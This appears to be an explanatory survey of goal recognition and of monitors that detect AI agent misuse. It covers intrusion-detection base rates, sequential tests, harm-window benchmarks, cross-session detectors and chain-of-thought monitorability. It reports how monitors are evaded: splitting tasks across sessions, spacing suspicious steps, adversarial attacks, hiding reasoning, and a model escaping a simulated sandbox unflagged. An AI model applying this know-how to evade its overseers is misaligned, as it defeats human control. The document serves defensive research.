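The rule assumes that people make the ten-thousandth check as carefully as the first. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson explains why this is a problem for intrusion detection. People tend to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget the *base rate*, which is how often the thing it detects occurs. If a medical test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, only about 1% of those who test positive are sick.

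Axelsson applies this to a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. There are two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records are signs of an intrusion. If a detector flags all 20 and also raises a false alarm for one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it raises a false alarm for one in 1,000, only 2% are. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of the alarms would still be genuine if the detector flagged only 70% of the signs.

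Studies of power stations and factories suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Axelsson adds that burglars have long had reason to break in during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

In the office, a check costs 1 and has an average benefit of 20,000 / 10,000, or 2, if the checker always spots a leak. If the checker has grown careless and spots fewer than half of the leaks, the checks are no longer worthwhile. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's filter flagged 2.4% of normal walkers, which would be an even greater burden on human attention. At an airport with 100,000 passengers a day, that rate would flag about 2,400 people daily.

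### How much weak evidence is enough

For a costly response such as suspending an account, the company needs more evidence first. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how long to go on collecting it. In his *sequential test*, the observer multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the observations as they arrive. The observer acts when the product reaches an upper limit A, clears the agent when it falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise waits for another observation. If α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and β the acceptable rate of missed cases, the limits are approximately

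A = (1 − β) / α

B = β / (1 − α)

Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a thief. A needless suspension costs 1,000 and a theft 20,000, so the company should suspend an account once the odds of theft reach 1 to 20. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so A must be about 500. The test then falsely accuses about one innocent account in 500, or 20 for each thief.

How long this takes depends on how differently thieves and other users behave. The average evidence per observation, when the goal is harmful, is

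D = sum over the possible observations x of P(x | harmful) × ln [P(x | harmful) / P(x | innocent)]

and the average number of observations needed to catch a thief is roughly

n = ln(A) / D

For example, suppose that half of the files an ordinary account opens contain customer records. The table shows how many files the company has to watch a thief open, if each choice of file is independent of the others:

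| Share of customer records among a thief's files | Average number of files before suspension |
|---|---|
| 90% | 17 |
| 60% | 309 |
| 55% | 1,240 |
| 51% | 31,000 |
| 50% | no number is enough |

When the shares are close, halving the difference between them makes the test about four times as long. If they are equal, every likelihood ratio is 1, D is 0 and the product never changes. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, so combining the same independent evidence in a different way would not shorten the average test. If 60% of the files a thief opens are customer records and the thief needs only 200 files, the theft will usually be finished before the company has enough evidence.

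Kaluža and colleagues studied a case in which the evidence is weak and the observations are not independent. They simulated an airport with ten security officers and a suspicious passenger who tries to avoid them. A single change of direction near an officer means little, so their system first estimates how suspicious each encounter is and then combines the encounters. They compared five ways of doing this. The second and third columns below are for the threshold that best balanced missed suspects against false alarms, and the last is for a threshold low enough to catch every suspect:

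| How the system combines encounters | Suspects caught | Flags that were correct | Normal passengers flagged when it catches every suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the suspicious ones | 62% | 46% | 100% |
| Treat them as independent and multiply | 86% | 58% | 27% |
| Model changes in the passenger's intentions | 60% | 71% | 53% |
| Add up expected costs | 86% | 72% | 26% |
| Give more weight to repeated suspicious encounters | 91% | 91% | 22% |

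The last method, which was new, did best, but a fifth of the cases in the data were suspects. If only one passenger in 10,000 were a suspect, catching every suspect would mean flagging about 2,200 innocent people for each one. The new method also lowers a passenger's score after each run of normal encounters, so a passenger could keep their score down by spacing out suspicious encounters.

More observations improved detection considerably. Kaluža and colleagues repeated the driving test with 100 dangerous drivers and 1,000 safe ones, using a score that reaches 1 when a method catches every dangerous driver without a false alarm. As the number of observations increased from 25 to 125, the score rose from 0.63 to 1.00 for the new method and from 0.54 to 0.95 for adding up expected costs. However, a driver who has been observed zigzagging 125 times has already endangered others for some time.

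### Early and timely recognition

Recognition is early if most of the plan is still to come. It is timely if the observer can still prevent the harm:

time of recognition + time needed to respond ≤ last moment at which the response works

In Geib and Goldman's library of computer attacks, the third step distinguishes a data thief from a vandal. At that step the thief gains administrator rights but has not yet copied the data, so someone who can cut the connection quickly will prevent the theft. The vandal's third step is to change the web page, which is the harm itself, so the observer recognises that goal too late to prevent it.

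The office account reveals its goal only when it sends the file. If the file leaves at once, recognition comes too late, and the company has to rely on checks during the ambiguous steps. The company could instead hold every outgoing file until someone has checked the address. The worst-case distinctiveness would still be 4, and recognition would come no earlier, but it would come before the file left.

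Holding the files would also reduce the number of checks. Suppose, as before, that 99% of leaks and one backup in a thousand go to the outside address. Of 10,000 exports, about 11 would go there, one leak and ten backups sent by mistake. Someone would have to investigate 11 files instead of 10,000. Even the ten mistakes would be worth stopping, because they too would send customer data outside the company.

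Some observers can simply ask the agent what it is doing. Asking too often annoys people, so Fagundes, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2014), in *Dealing with Ambiguity in Plan Recognition under Time Constraints*, worked out when a question is justified. Their recogniser extends Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's fast filter. It records how long it took in past cases to get from a given observation to a single remaining explanation, and uses the average to predict how long the current case will take. It then compares this prediction with a *recognition deadline*, the time within which a response would still be effective. It also estimates how likely each explanation is from how often it was right before. There are four possibilities:

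| | One explanation is likely enough | No explanation is likely enough |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition expected before the deadline | Wait, and assume the likely one if time runs out | Waiting is possible, but leaves nothing to act on if time runs out |
| Recognition expected after the deadline | Act on the likely one without confirmation | Ask the agent |

Fagundes and colleagues tested the estimates in a small simulation, but they did not test whether the estimates led to good decisions. In one situation, after six updates, the predicted time settled at about 21 time steps.

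This scheme has a serious weakness with rare harms. In the office, the recogniser would assign a 99.99% probability to a backup, so it would never ask, even though a check is worthwhile. An observer could fix this by comparing expected losses instead of using one level of certainty for every goal. A question is also of little use if a thief can answer "backup", and an average recognition time is of little use if an agent delays recognition on purpose.

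The last chance to respond can come well before the harm. *Models of Intervention* (Weerawardhana, Whitley and Roberts, 2022) describes a user who is stacking lettered blocks to spell CUP while a competitor tries to make the stack spell CUT. The user can't see the block with the letter T. Once the competitor has put T on top of P, the user can no longer avoid spelling CUT, although three more actions follow before the word is complete. A recogniser that uses Ramírez and Geffner's cost difference ranks CUT first only when it observes T being put on P. This is early enough if the observer can hold each action for approval, but too late if the observer sees actions only after they happen.

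An agent can also cause harm without intending to. In another example from Weerawardhana and colleagues, a user crosses a grid from W1 to Z3, unaware of a pit at Y3 that lies on some of the shortest routes. The observer uses the cost difference to decide whether the user is heading for Z3 or the pit, but the two goals remain tied at every step until the user falls in.

The user does not intend to go to the pit, so listing it as a candidate goal is the wrong approach. Weerawardhana and colleagues instead use a planner to generate ways the user might continue, and train a program to tell the safe continuations from the unsafe ones. On their test problems, this predicted the need to intervene better than three existing plan recognisers. A version for human players of a sliding-vehicle puzzle, which uses the moves so far rather than possible continuations, also did better than the recognisers.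 Caglar and Sreedharan likewise use a planner to detect when people who misunderstand a task may be heading for an undesirable state.

In the grid example, an observer who knows about the pit could let the user walk as far as Y2 and block only the step to Y3. The route through Z2 is just as short, so this would not lengthen the user's path.

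## AI agents given a harmful task in harmless pieces

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the conversation so far, writes a message or uses a tool such as an email account, reads the result and continues. If someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, the agent may carry out all of them without recognising the harm. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had split up an espionage campaign against thirty targets in this way, and that it had uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*).

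The usual safeguard is a monitor, a second system, often another language model, that reads the interaction and flags suspected harm. Like an online goal recogniser, it has to infer the goal from the steps taken so far, as new ones arrive.

### No list of goals and no domain model

Most recognisers in earlier sections chose from a short list of candidate goals and worked from a plan library or a domain model. A monitor usually has no such list, library or model. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) treats the set of harmful goals as unknowable in advance, so any written safety policy covers only part of it. In effect, the monitor chooses between two candidates, "harmful" and "harmless", each covering countless plans. It must also rely on a language model's general knowledge of what each action makes possible, an approach that gave mixed results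 on the classical test problems.

Another difference is that when a user splits up a task, the user has the goal and the agent takes the steps, often without any information about their purpose. A thief in the office both wants the customer table and takes the steps to get it.

In exchange, the monitor can read what the user asks for. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, argues that requests are better evidence than the logs on which computer security has traditionally relied. The user's goal shapes the request, the request shapes what the agent does, and the agent's actions leave a log. Information can get lost at each stage but not added, so

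I(goal; request) ≥ I(goal; execution) ≥ I(goal; log)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

The inequality limits what an ideal observer could learn from each source, but it doesn't guarantee that the requests reveal much. In a split task, the user has worded each request to look harmless. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) reach the opposite conclusion to Azarafrooz. They argue that a monitor should look at what the agent has produced, because a user can reword a request more easily than disguise a working result.

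### Reading the requests as they accumulate

In June 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a monitor for harmful tasks split into harmless requests. As Pramod and colleagues describe it, after each new request the monitor reads all the user's requests so far, estimates the probability of a harmful aim, and stops the conversation if the estimate passes a threshold. Chen and colleagues tried ten language models as monitors. Small models did better than more expensive reasoning models when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

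The test collection includes 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks for agents. The harmful tasks have three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven. In each harmful task, one request is marked as the point where the harmful goal becomes achievable. A monitor gets full credit for flagging the task at that request or any earlier one.

Pramod and colleagues reimplemented nine versions of the monitor's prompt and ran them on two other language models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. The advantage of examples and step-by-step reasoning largely disappeared. With Gemma, the four versions with worked examples gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of the harmless conversations. Step-by-step reasoning made the monitor write 49 to 80 times as much text and improved its accuracy only slightly. With Qwen3.6, it slightly reduced accuracy.

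### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues object to crediting a monitor for flagging the first request, because a monitor that stops conversations so early would be too disruptive to use. They built a benchmark of about 6,200 synthetic transcripts in which the monitor has to raise a flag at the right time. The benchmark includes Chen and colleagues' tasks, for which Gemma filled in the agent's replies and actions, and a second version of the harmful tasks with unrelated harmless requests mixed in.

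Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent executes the harmful goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, the agent drafts an email that tricks employees into revealing their passwords. The window opens at message 25, when the agent says it will send the email, rather than at the draft, because an unsent draft harms nobody. It closes at message 68, when the agent sends stolen financial data to an outsider. The median window for a split task is 10 messages long.

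The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, each of which gave a suspicion score to every message it assessed. They used the *area under the curve* (AUC) to measure how well the scores separated harmful from harmless transcripts. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript has a higher top score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC does not depend on where in the transcript the top score occurs.

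The table shows results for four configurations on split tasks, with Gemma as the monitor. For the third column, the researchers chose the threshold that put the most first flags inside the window while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts. For the last three columns, they fixed the threshold beforehand using a separate set of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor assesses | AUC | First flag in window, best threshold | In window, fixed threshold | Before window | After window or never |
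|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, seen alone | 0.90 | 33% | 33% | 44% | 23% |
| The overall intention of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 17% | 4% | 89% | 7% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 43% | 21% | 74% | 5% |
| Suspicious quotations picked from the conversation | 0.95 | 50% | 38% | 52% | 10% |

The monitor that assesses the whole conversation's intention has the highest AUC but the worst timing. Even with the most favourable threshold, its first flag falls inside the window in only 17% of harmful transcripts. The best configuration with Gemma reaches 50%, and the best with Qwen3.6 reaches 54%. A company would have to set its threshold in advance, so it could expect results closer to the lower figures in the fourth column.

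Some of the poor timing is an artefact of the scoring. The window always opens at a message from the agent, but the whole-conversation monitor also scores the user's messages. It often flags the user's request, one message before the agent agrees to it, and this counts as too early. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores for the agent's messages, its best result rose from 17% to 41%.

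Mixing in unrelated requests made little difference. With Gemma, the share of harmful transcripts flagged fell by one to five percentage points. Interleaved tasks had been much harder for the recognisers that had to assign every action to a plan.

The pieces in this benchmark are also less harmless than descriptions of such attacks usually suggest. A monitor that sees only one message at a time has an AUC of 0.90, and in 60% of the transcripts with a labelled window, the agent committed to some other harmful act before the final one. A task like the office theft, in which every step before the last is ordinary work, would be much harder for a monitor that sees only the actions.

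### Is an early flag a mistake?

Few of the monitors' failures on split tasks were late flags. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 flags that came more than one message before the window. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email or searching for someone's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was probably late, and one had no good reason.

These 18 flags look like successes by the standards of goal recognition, which favor early answers. Pramod and colleagues partly agree, since they call their timing score a lower bound on detection. If flags up to 16 messages before the window also count, the best configuration's result rises from 50% to 86%.

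Flagging an agent early can interrupt harmless work, because harmful and harmless tasks often begin with the same steps. A company may want a deceptive email for its own staff's security training, for example, and a monitor that flags the draft would interrupt that work too. The benchmark does not measure how often this would happen, because most of its harmless transcripts are ordinary tasks whose early steps do not look criminal. A monitor can raise few false alarms on those transcripts and still flag nearly everyone who prepares security training.

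The closest thing to such a test is a set of 548 harmful conversations that the researchers cut off at about the point where the window opens and ended with a refusal by the agent. At a threshold that flags at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts, the whole-conversation monitor flagged 95% of these 548 conversations, and the monitor that assesses the agent's latest action flagged 47%. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent was about to decline, although the user had been pursuing a harmful goal. The whole-conversation monitor even gave the refusals an average score of 9.3 out of 10. That score makes sense as a measure of the user's intention, since a refusal that mentions fraud is further evidence of fraud, but not as a measure of what the agent is doing.

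Whether an early flag is a mistake therefore depends on what the monitor is meant to recognise and what happens after a flag. Stopping the conversation at the first draft would penalise many legitimate users. A brief review could be worthwhile on much weaker evidence, for the same reason as the quick checks on the office exports.

Even brief reviews would be a heavy burden at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers would see about 1,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Pramod and colleagues also tried limiting the rate to 2%. They tested three main configurations with Gemma on split tasks and on another type of attack, and in five of the six cases no threshold met the limit.

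The other type of attack is *prompt injection*, in which a harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool result, such as an incoming email. The monitor that assesses the latest action had an AUC of 0.985 on these attacks. The whole-conversation monitor had an AUC of only 0.52, barely better than guessing, because the harmful instruction appears in the transcript whether or not the agent follows it.

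All these figures come from simulated conversations in which one model wrote all the agents' messages and made up the tool results. That model had been told the harmful goal, which could have left clues for the monitors in the transcripts. A small check found little sign of this. When the researchers regenerated 50 harmful transcripts without telling the model the goal, the AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881.

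The labels are less certain. A language model, Claude Opus 5, decided where each window for a split task opens. A model from another company relabelled 40 of the transcripts and chose the same message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all, which is also the main question in judging an early flag.

The users in the benchmark are also not trying to defeat a particular monitor. Pramod and colleagues cite a study by Najt and colleagues that tested 40 attacks designed to evade one. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of them in all ten attempts, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The adversary in that study was the agent, so the result does not apply directly to users who split up tasks. It is still a reason not to treat an AUC of 0.96 as a measure of security.

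### Adding up capabilities across sessions

An agent usually starts each session without the earlier conversations, while the user keeps everything produced in them. If a harmful task is split across sessions, a monitor that checks one session at a time has access to only a fragment of it. Isak and Dressman compared ways of giving nine models the same two harmful tasks. When they made all the requests in one message, the models completed at least half of the task in 19% of attempts. When they made each request in a new session, the share rose to 37%, although two models were largely unaffected.

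Their detector, Magnet, resembles a plan library without the order of the steps. Experts write a list of the capabilities that each type of attack requires. For a fraudulent email campaign, the list might consist of a form that collects passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a website. A language model then reads the agent's outputs from each session and marks every capability on the list as present (1) or absent (0). The record for a user is

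V = v₁ OR v₂ OR ... OR vₙ

where vⱼ is the row of ones and zeros for session j. If one session produced the form and another the template, the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) combine to (1, 1, 0). Magnet flags the user when the record contains a set share of the capabilities for any attack. Harmless sessions add nothing to the record, and repeating a step doesn't change it.

Isak and Dressman tested three detectors on 336 cases. In the table, *precision* is the share of flags that were correct and *recall* is the share of attacks that were flagged. Magnet's precision is calculated from its recall and its F1 score of 84%, which combines precision and recall.

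| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each session assessed separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from linking the sessions at all. Magnet leads the detector that keeps 20 messages by only three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance in a test of this size.

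If half of the cases were attacks, a precision of 95% means about six false alarms among 168 harmless cases, a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. At that rate, if one user in 10,000 were an attacker, Magnet would flag nearly 500 innocent users for each attacker it caught. The rate could also rise over time, because the record keeps every entry. A web developer might build a login form in March, write an email template in June and set up hosting in October, all for different clients. Magnet would combine them into one plan, much as Kautz's theory treated Leo's shotgun and his visit to the bank as parts of a robbery.

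Like any plan library, the list covers only the attacks its authors thought of. The test covered two types of attack. Isak and Dressman assumed that the attacker uses a single account and does not adapt to the detector.

Giving a language model the complete record of every session did not work well in Azarafrooz's tests. A monitor that read every message in order lost about half of its recall on attacks that were visible only across sessions, although the record fitted easily into the model's memory. A monitor that assessed each session separately lost about as much. Recall held up only when a program first selected the 50 most informative messages. The test had only 54 scenarios in each of its two sets, and 12 of them were attacks of this kind.

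Banerjee and colleagues proved that recognizing a plan divided among several accounts is hard in general. Brown and colleagues' program avoids searching through every possible team of accounts by grouping requests with similar content, whichever account they come from. When a group has accumulated enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together.

Simulated attacks were hidden among 100 times as many harmless conversations. The program detected 85% of the attacks while refusing a request in 4.3% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that assessed each conversation separately had to disrupt 9% of the harmless conversations to detect as many attacks. The new program also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Its advantage was larger when there were only ten times as many harmless conversations, and a real service has a far higher proportion of them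 than either test.

### What linking sessions costs in privacy

Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor as a surveillance mechanism over users' interactions. Linking sessions extends that surveillance. A company can delete each conversation after assessing it separately, but to detect plans spread over several conversations it has to keep some information about every user, and almost all users are innocent.

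Magnet stores fairly little, since a row of ones and zeros takes up much less space than the conversations and reveals less. But an entry recording that a user holds two of the three components of a crime is itself sensitive, and the user cannot correct it. Deleting entries after some months would protect users and reduce false alarms, but Magnet would then miss slower plans. Brown and colleagues' program sends only a small fraction of requests for joint review, but it has to process and group everyone's requests to find them.

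Isak and Dressman suggest detecting attackers who use several accounts by looking for links through payment details, devices or internet addresses. Families, schools and offices share devices and addresses, so a detector could combine the capabilities of people who are not working together. This would make the detector more intrusive and increase the number of false alarms.

The test results make a reasonable case for linking sessions within one account, for a limited time and for serious harms, because recall rose from 45% to 72% or more with almost no loss of precision. The case for linking people through devices and addresses is weaker, because Isak and Dressman did not test it and some false alarms would fall on users whose only connection to an attacker is a shared network.

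### The agent's written reasoning

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a monitor can read this text for signs that the agent intends to misbehave. Classical recognisers had no such evidence. In the office, the first four actions reveal nothing about where the file will go, but a note in which the agent plans to use the outside address could reveal it before the first action.

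Reading an agent's reasoning helps most when the harmful goal is the agent's own. An agent that receives a harmful task in pieces may have no information about the goal, in which case its reasoning can't reveal it. The agent's explanations can even make its actions look more innocent. In a small test by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor that read the whole conversation flagged 70% of 50 harmful transcripts. It flagged 72% when the researchers hid the user's stated intentions, and 84% when they also hid the agent's explanations.

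Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI models' written reasoning might not remain a reliable source of information. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported on its pre-release tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

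The institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The limit for the earlier models tested was about six minutes. A model that can do more without writing leaves less for a monitor to read. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this was still difficult for them over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

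OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the same two abilities. The researchers call them imperfect indicators, but conclude that models will get harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

Monitoring only the actions is not a full substitute. In another of the institute's tests, models tried to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version of the environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the institute tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. When escape required the most complex actions, the monitor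 caught almost every attempt.
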